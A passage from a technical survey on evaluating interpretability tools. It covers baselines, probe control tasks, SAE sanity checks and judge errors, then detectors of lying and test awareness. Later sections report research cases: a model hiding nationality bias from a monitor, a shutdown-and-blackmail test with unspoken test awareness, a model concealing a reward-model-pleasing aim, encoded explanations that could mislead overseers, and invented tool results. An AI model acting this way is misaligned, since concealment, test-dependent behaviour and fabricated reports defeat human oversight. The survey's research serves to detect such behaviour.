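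They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit made up of units that recur in the circuits of at least half of the task's prompts. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's recurring units and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average drop caused by ablating other tasks' recurring units. The table gives the typical consistency and, in percentage points, the average difference between the drops.

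| Units and ranking method | Consistency (%) | Extra damage to own task |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of large components were stable from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. On most tasks, these circuits still passed the usual test of necessity, because ablating them did more harm than ablating the same number of random components of the same kind. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred across prompts. In Gemma 2, SAE features behaved much like neurons. The main results held whether the researchers replaced the ablated activations with zeros or with averages.

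In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole feedforward layers. Li and Subramani suggest that such layers do general work that every task needs. Similarly, all three games needed many of the same transistors in the microprocessor. The overlap may therefore be a correct finding that the model reuses its parts, but calling the result "the addition circuit" would be a mistake. A benchmark that ablates a circuit should also measure the damage to unrelated tasks.

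The choice of discovery method also had a large effect. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For large components, the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

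## Baselines, null models and statistical errors

Researchers discovered that a language model's "addition circuit" wasn't specific to addition only because they also ablated its circuits for other tasks. Every benchmark needs comparisons like this, because a tool can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

People who use these tools often skip such checks. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it.

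### Six controls

A benchmark builder can add controls in this order:

1. A trivial baseline, such as guessing the most common answer or outlining the edges in a picture. If it matches the tool, the test doesn't require any information about the network.
2. The strongest black-box method, with the same budget. This guards against the elicitation confounder.
3. The same tool on a network with random weights. Anything it still finds comes from the input data or the network's design, and not from training.
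4. Shuffled labels. If the result survives, it doesn't depend on the relationship between inputs and right answers.
5. Repeated runs with different random seeds, to rule out a lucky run.
6. A reserved set of tasks, to rule out a tool that works only on the tasks its makers used to develop it.

The early controls can save work on the later ones, since there is little point in repeating an experiment 20 times if an edge detector does as well as the interpretability tool. Researchers have to set aside the reserved tasks at the start, even though they use them last.

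### Saliency maps from random networks

If a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes whenever the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular attribution methods respond to changes in the weights. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

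Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signed scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, soon had no correlation with the originals, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss that the explanation had changed. The outline survives partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, for example, the background scores zero whatever the weights are.

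Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks reproduced more than 95% of those labels on the training examples. These networks could only have memorised the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

A random network's map may look right because the picture contains only one thing to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on these pictures, since its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and looked different for the random one. The test's result therefore depends on the data as well as the tool. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless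 pixel scores would pass easily.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types, using activations from the early language model ELMo. It might succeed because the activations represent parts of speech, or because it uses them only to identify each word and has memorised that "table", for example, is usually a noun.

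Fully shuffled labels wouldn't reveal this, because a word's label would change at random from one sentence to the next and memorising it would be useless. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead gave each word one random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

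The table gives their results in percent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large one can learn almost any labelling. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

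Control tasks are also imperfect baselines. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language, whereas in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had indicated the opposite. Part of the control score may come from the activations, which identify the word, rather than from the probe.

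*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which avoids having to tune probes for selectivity. A probe that has to memorise a long list of labels gets a worse score even if it is accurate.

Control tasks work best when they preserve the suspected shortcut and destroy everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising an activation's position. The control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on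 a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Readable features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

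The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained networks had a clearer advantage among the smallest models. The researchers also checked that the scoring could fail by feeding a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance.

One likely reason for the high scores is that random weights preserve much of the structure of text. A random network converts the word "trainers" to the same input vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature that detects it, and one feature in an untrained Pythia did respond to "trainers". Describing that feature as a "trainers" detector is accurate, but the description reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

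Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The average scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average explanation score is not evidence that SAEs learn more from trained networks than from random ones.

### Random features in a trained network

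*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the network. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. In the mildest baseline, each direction starts out random and can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

On Gemma 2 2B, this baseline nearly matched ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.88 against their 0.90 for explanations and 0.79 against their 0.85 for reconstruction. It did at least as well at editing one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving other facts unchanged. But these directions are not very random by the end of training, because a similarity of 0.8 allows each one to turn by up to 37 degrees as it learns.

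Stricter baselines did clearly worse. With completely fixed directions, the reconstruction score was 0.58 and the editing score was about 0.6, while an ordinary SAE scored about 0.73 on editing. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had explanations that scored above 0.7.

When sparse probing used only the single best feature for each concept, an SAE with fixed random directions was right 70% of the time, the same as an ordinary SAE. These SAEs had 73,728 features, and with so many to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

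These checks show that high scores on the standard tests don't prove that an SAE's features are valid. They also show that learning the directions helps with reconstruction and editing, but not whether the model itself uses the learned features. Other researchers have begun to use the same controls. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies numerical summaries of places on Earth, trained 18 SAEs with fixed random directions alongside 90 ordinary ones.

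### Ten thousand tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Searching through SAE features carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 inactive features, meaning features that have no real connection with whether a review is positive. A feature counts as a discovery if its p-value is below 1%, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. On average, the test will produce

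10,000 × 0.01 = 100

false discoveries. If the SAE also has 50 real sentiment features and the test finds them all, two thirds of the 150 discoveries are false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, keeps the chance of even one false discovery below about 1%, but it may miss weak real features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. If the real features in this example stand out clearly, a limit of 10% would return about 55 features, five or six of them false.

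Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied another method of this kind to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small Pythia model. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the sentiment labels. It then selects the features that predict sentiment sufficiently better than their knockoffs. With the expected share of false selections limited to 10%, it selected 129 features, about 13 of which might be false.

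Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a real feature can fail the test if its signal is weak or if another feature carries the same information. The 10% limit also depends on the activations being normally distributed, which is doubtful for SAE features because they are zero most of the time. Passing the test shows only that a feature predicts sentiment, not that it contributes to the model's answers.

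### An explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers need to do more than correct for multiple tests. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, because researchers infer it from a limited sample of what the network does. They should therefore state which questions about the network the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should also report how much the explanation varies with the data, the random seed and their own choices, and test it against a stated alternative.

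One alternative is that a random network would have given an equally good result. To test this, researchers apply the tool to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

If two out of 100 random networks do at least as well, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, because its lowest possible value is then 1/21.

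Comparing a trained network with random versions of it can overturn results that look convincing. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but their results were not distinguishable on any layer from those of probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A probe can still detect traces of words such as "awful" after they pass through random layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the random versions.

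Comparing trained layers with random ones can also support a finding. In a small Pythia model, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some information about location.

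Testing thousands of features separately this way would take a lot of compute, because a threshold of one in a million requires about a million random networks. Researchers can instead run a single test that compares the best feature score in the real network with the best score in each random network.

The framework doesn't determine which alternative to test. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising one layer tests whether that layer contributed. Comparing the network with an earlier checkpoint tests whether later training added anything. A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that researchers could still set up the task so that their favoured explanation wins, and asks only that they report their choices. It also calls beating a random network a low bar, and several incompatible explanations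 may clear it. A benchmark builder can do better by choosing the most plausible rival explanation as the alternative before seeing any results.

The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands, which would be unreasonable for research meant to generate hypotheses. Benchmarks should still meet these demands.

### Luck, tuning and unequal effort

The same tool can score differently each time a test is run. Chanin scored the same SAE five times on each of several popular tests, changing only the random seed. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be to count as reliably different. On the most reliable test, a form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, the average score was 0.800 and two scores had to differ by only 0.008. Targeted probe perturbation, which uses two datasets, measures whether switching off a few features damages one classifier more than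 others. In one setting, its average score was 0.094 and two scores had to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average.

Training adds more variation. Chanin trained four versions of one type of SAE with three seeds each, and on several tests the best version was different for each seed. He also found that some scores got worse as training went on. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, with 500 features switched off, gave an untrained SAE better scores than a trained one, which is a good reason to include an untrained SAE as a control.

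A single random seed might be enough to support a claim about the activations as a whole, but not a claim about one SAE feature. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that SAEs whose starting weights come from different seeds learn different features, but its measurements of the activations as a whole were nearly identical across three seeds.

Repeating training with different seeds may also miss other sources of random variation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used four seeds to train its tool for describing SAE features, and one of its scores was 77.5 with a standard deviation of 1.7. All four versions described the same 100 features, so the standard deviation doesn't include variation from the choice of features. In a separate comparison, the tool beat existing descriptions by 6.7 points on one score, with a p-value of 0.036. The study made at least four such comparisons, so the Bonferroni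 threshold would be 0.0125 or lower, and this result would not pass. Two larger leads over the same descriptions, of 24.5 and 19 points, would easily pass.

Tuning can make a tool look better through luck alone. Suppose researchers try 78 versions of a tool, as the coding agent in *Pando* did, and all are equally good, but each score has an independent random error of about one point. The best version will then appear about 2.4 points better than it is. A team that tries 78 versions of its own tool but only one version of the baseline gives its tool this unearned advantage. Researchers should therefore report how many versions of each method they tried. Ideally, someone who wants the baseline to win should tune it. Using the same settings for both methods is still unfair if someone chose those settings to suit the tool.

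Reserved tasks reveal this kind of false progress, because a lucky score on one set of tasks is unlikely to recur on another. The reserved tasks should differ from the development tasks in more than their examples. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* mentions a case in which researchers used chat data to identify an SAE feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Testing on reserved chats would not have exposed the problem. Because developers keep whatever changes raise the score, reserved tasks lose their value with use, and a long-running benchmark needs new ones from time to time.

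### Errors by language-model judges

Many of these scores depend on a language model's judgement, largely because using a model is cheap. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), EleutherAI made scoring explanations about 150 times cheaper than OpenAI's original method by using open models and asking them only whether a text would activate a feature. But language models make mistakes as judges, and few benchmarks measure their error rates.

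In an example from a different task, Moshkovitz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a definition, it would produce about the same percentage even if no paper had one. Its error rate on this question may be much lower, but 25 answers spread over all the questions are too few to show that.

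On a benchmark, a tool with a true success rate of s gets a score of

as + b(1 − s),

where a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, true rates of 20% and 40% become 26% and 42%. The gap shrinks, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the judge treats tools differently. Suppose it accepts 25% of the wrong answers from a tool that writes fluent reports. If that tool's true rate is 20%, it scores 38%, while a plainer tool with a true rate of 30% scores only 34%.

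Repeating the judgement reduces some errors. *The Model Organism Lottery* uses the majority of five votes to decide whether a feature's label is relevant. If each vote had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the judge gets a technical term wrong, it will probably repeat the error in all five votes.

Human checks can catch such shared errors. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators. But it scores only features that have passed filters for how strongly and in how many contexts they activate, so a method that produces many useless features could still do well. A benchmark should report how many features its filters removed. Human annotators should check a random sample of answers from every tool, including answers the judge rejected, without knowing which tool produced each one.

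## Testing tools on properties with no known answer

Human annotators can catch a judge's errors only if they can work out the right answers themselves. Nobody can do that for some of the properties developers most want to detect, such as whether a model is lying, what it believes, and whether it thinks someone is testing it.

### Why watching and asking don't settle it

Suppose a model tells a customer that a refund has arrived when it hasn't. The model may be lying or may have misread the records, and the message would be the same either way. Asking "Did you just lie?" won't help much, because a lying model can lie again and an honest one may be unable to explain its mistake. It is also hard to establish what a model believes. A chat model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in the next, and neither statement is obviously the sincere one.

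Good behaviour in a safety test is also ambiguous, since the model may have recognised the test or may always behave that way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test lets it put together clues it hadn't combined while it was answering. A "yes" would then show what the model can infer once asked rather than what it suspected during the test.

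A label also depends on how the property is defined. Suppose a model plays a murderer in a story and denies the crime. This may count as a lie if lying means stating something you believe is false, but not if it means trying to give someone a false belief, because the user knows it's a story. Two careful labellers could therefore label this transcript differently even if they agreed on every fact about the model.

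John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that half of the ground-truth problem is defining what a tool is meant to find. Interpreting numbers in a network means saying what they represent, such as a car or a goal, so the tool's ground truth is a precise concept of that thing, which Wentworth calls its "True Name". Researchers can check an account of a network that does modular addition because they have exact definitions of modular addition and Fourier components. They have no such definition of a lie or a belief, and collecting more transcripts won't provide one.

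A detector may be useful without meeting this standard. People built useful thermometers long before physicists could define temperature exactly. They checked that different thermometers agreed and that the readings rose when they added heat. Researchers can try similar checks on a lie detector, though they have less reason to assume that all lies have one thing in common.

### What counts as a lie

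Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the shortage of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome.

Plenty of deception isn't strategic. A stick insect deceives predators with its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, perhaps because it has learned that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what an opponent will think. We could test whether the dog is being strategic by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting from habit.

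Smith and colleagues apply the same distinction to a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned this concealment or just picked up a habit of wording. Labelling the summaries as deceptive in a benchmark assumes that the concealment was planned.

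Role-play causes a different ambiguity, because the model may be writing fiction rather than lying. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the answer read like a novel, with the agent snapping to attention and speaking in a steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses.

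A model instructed to role-play may say false things because the prompt seems to request fiction, much as an actor speaks false lines without trying to fool the audience. A strategic liar has a purpose of its own and needs the listener to believe the lie. Both can produce the same words, so a detector trained on role-play may learn to recognise fiction instead of strategic lying.

Some false answers are better explained as clumsy attempts to obey the user than as deception. In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single letter, and said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

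A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this identity. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a labeller who relied on what Gemini says in other conversations would wrongly call it a lie.

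Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief helps us predict what it does. This works fairly well for animals, because we usually know what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food in it. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, so different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour. In a conversation, the model's only actions are further statements. Models that run programs or move files may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

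A popular workaround is to label a transcript deceptive if the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but this method labels a transcript "honest" whenever the model deceives without writing down a plan. Training a false belief into the model doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers must still check whether the model believes it. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the simplest way to check.

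### How label errors change the winner

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 statements, and 100 of the labels are wrong because the labellers counted role-play as lying. A perfect detector scores 90% because it disagrees with those 100 labels, while a detector that copies the labellers' errors scores 100% despite being wrong about those 100 statements, so developers who choose the detector with the higher score will choose the worse one.

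Random labelling errors would do less damage. On average, they would shrink the gaps between detectors but leave the ranking unchanged, as would a judge that errs equally often for every tool. The ranking becomes unreliable when the labellers' errors follow a pattern that a detector can learn.

Rechecking only the statements on which a detector and the labels disagree would show that the perfect detector is right, but it would miss the detector that copies the errors, because that detector never disagrees with the labels. A random sample of 200 statements would contain about 20 of the wrong labels. Rechecking the sample helps only if the new labellers use a better definition of lying, because labellers who also count role-play as lying will confirm all 20.

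### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach is to train a detector on cases where people know the answers and hope that it works where they don't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models on tasks such as judging whether a sum is right. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high. For 25 + 17, a model would accept 42 when the prompt contained Alice and 52 when it contained Bob.

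The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter, and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would accept 52 in Bob's prompts. One that tracked the right answer would accept 42, even though the model itself rejected it. The score was the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered,

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

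Each term is the probability of ranking a random true statement above a random false one. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap, which is a score of about 0.79 given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 89% of the gap when the questions were no harder than those in training.

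Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without recovering the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the probes' outputs were on new questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, even though the method had seen no examples from Bob. Such a warning would be useful even if nobody knew the correct answer.

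The best probe recovered 86% of the gap when the task was to judge whether one sentence implied another, but only 40% on science questions. Bob's errors were simple and came from narrow training, so they were probably closer to a reflex than to a strategy.

The researchers knew the answers even to the hard questions, because they needed them to score the probes. When people can answer a question, the truth is usually also what a well-informed person would say, so a probe may learn to detect either. Because Bob makes errors, researchers can tell whether a probe tracks the truth or what Bob accepts, but they can't tell whether it would repeat a mistake that every expert shares. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a detector trained on simple cases works on strategic deception without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test it on. They don't claim that such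 a detector will fail.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

Mallen and colleagues point out that a new method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing ones, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64/68).

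If the second detector makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the two always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. The independent pair agrees on 68% of the questions, so higher agreement can be a sign of shared mistakes.

Researchers can measure how often two methods fail on the same planted lies, then assume the pattern is similar for real lies. They can also choose methods that use different evidence, such as a probe on activations, an interrogation, and a log of which files the model opened. Two probes trained on the same labels are a poor choice, because both may have learned to classify role-play as lying.

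*Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists questions of this kind that the institute believes nobody has studied. These include whether combining activation monitoring with deliberate interrogation works better than either alone, and whether several detectors together can outperform a single probe. The agenda also includes the question of whether a supposed detector of the model's beliefs might instead be detecting the model's representation of the user's beliefs, a fault that two methods could share even if they agreed perfectly.

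### Predictions that can fail

Researchers can't observe why a model did something, but they can predict whether it would still do it after a particular change. *Would this change your answer?* used such predictions in its main experiment on tools. In one case, Gemma 3 read a function called randomNum(max, min) and stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. If the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma, renaming them "a" and "b" should prevent the mistake. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses before the renaming and in one of 30 after it.

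An AI agent found thousands of odd behaviours like this and ran such experiments on them. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the results from the transcript, alone or with access to SAE features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

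These experiments provide firm ground truth about what causes a model's behavior, but not about what the model believes. Renaming the parameters showed that the names mattered, but it didn't show what Gemma believed about the function. Researchers can get closer to a belief by changing what the model has reason to think while keeping the rest of the task the same. For example, if a model lies about a failed task to hide the failure from its supervisor, it should stop once it learns that the supervisor has read the log. A model that lies out of habit would probably continue.

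Other predictions can be tested only when new evidence is found. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had concluded early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such pairs. Because the tool had no part in creating that data, the discovery supports the descriptions much better than their plausibility alone does.

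However, researchers tend to publish the guesses that turn out well. Three confirmed predictions are much less impressive if the researchers made thirty than if they made only three. If researchers recorded each prediction before the search, with a deadline and a rule for what counts as failure, readers could see the success rate. Someone who has read only the transcripts should also record predictions for comparison, because "the model thinks the user is Russian" is an easy guess once the model has answered in Russian.

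### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the most ambitious attempt so far to read such properties directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train one in three steps:

1. They make two copies of the model they want to study, a verbaliser to write the descriptions and a reconstructor to rebuild the activations from them.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts that stop at random points and writes down what a language model must be "thinking about" at each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
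3. The two copies then train together on new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. A penalty keeps its style close to that of the summaries, so that people can still read it.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error / average squared error when always guessing the mean activation).

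It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The third step does not reward a description for being true.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can make up for this. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "trusted" and "tested" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but the descriptions would badly mislead a person reading them. Real NLAs may not use private codes like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. They had to test this separately because the reconstruction score alone could not have revealed a private code.

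### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an NLA to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. In the published example, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

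To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as "aware" if any of the 50 mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its responses.

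Nobody could check these figures against the model's real suspicions, so the researchers made three comparisons in which suspicion should change in a known direction. The last column of the table gives another explanation for each result.

| Comparison | Result | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | More awareness on evaluations | The NLA detects the format of a benchmark |
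| Adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested | More awareness after adding it and less after subtracting it, on all six evaluations | The added direction itself contains the idea of a test |
| Original prompts and more realistic versions | The same or less awareness on all 11 evaluations | The NLA detects artificial wording |

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this objection in general terms. The three comparisons show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also differ.

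Two descriptions that the grader counted as aware strengthen the objection. "Consistent with swebench task format" names a coding benchmark, and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" names a science benchmark. A model could recognise a benchmark's style without thinking that it is being tested, just as a student revising with old exam papers recognises exam-style questions without thinking that an exam is under way.

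Counting a transcript as aware because of a single description also magnifies small errors. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they checked by hand. But if it wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or 39% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The results from real use suggest a much lower error rate, because only two of 50 coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. However, ordinary coding sessions seldom look like exams, so they are weak evidence about the grader's errors on text that does. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which makes 5% a low threshold.

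The measure can miss suspicion too. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

A better experiment would vary the exam-like format and the evidence of a test separately. Researchers could put an exam-style question in a conversation that clearly comes from a student revising for finals, and in another conversation give the model ordinary office work with credible evidence that it is a test. An NLA that detects the format would mention testing more often in the first conversation, while one that detects the model's belief that it is being tested would mention it more often in the second. The activations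 might still represent only that the prompt contains evidence of a test, so the researchers would also have to check whether the model acted on that evidence.

### How NLAs do when the answer is known

Some tests with known answers support NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the model from the 2025 auditing game, which aims for high scores from its reward model and conceals this aim. Agents with an NLA discovered the aim without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the network. When NLAs were trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth also used for Opus 4.6, their output never mentioned reward models, though it did mention some of the model's individual biases. The absence of a property from an NLA's output is therefore poor evidence that the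 model lacks it.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with NLA descriptions than with the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had used in reading but couldn't report when asked. As NLA training continued, accuracy on a book's period peaked early and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving.

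The same study came closer to testing for lying by giving Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen invented a result without admitting it, then looked for phrases in the descriptions such as "mock license records". They knew the result was invented, but not whether Qwen knew. The scores also varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

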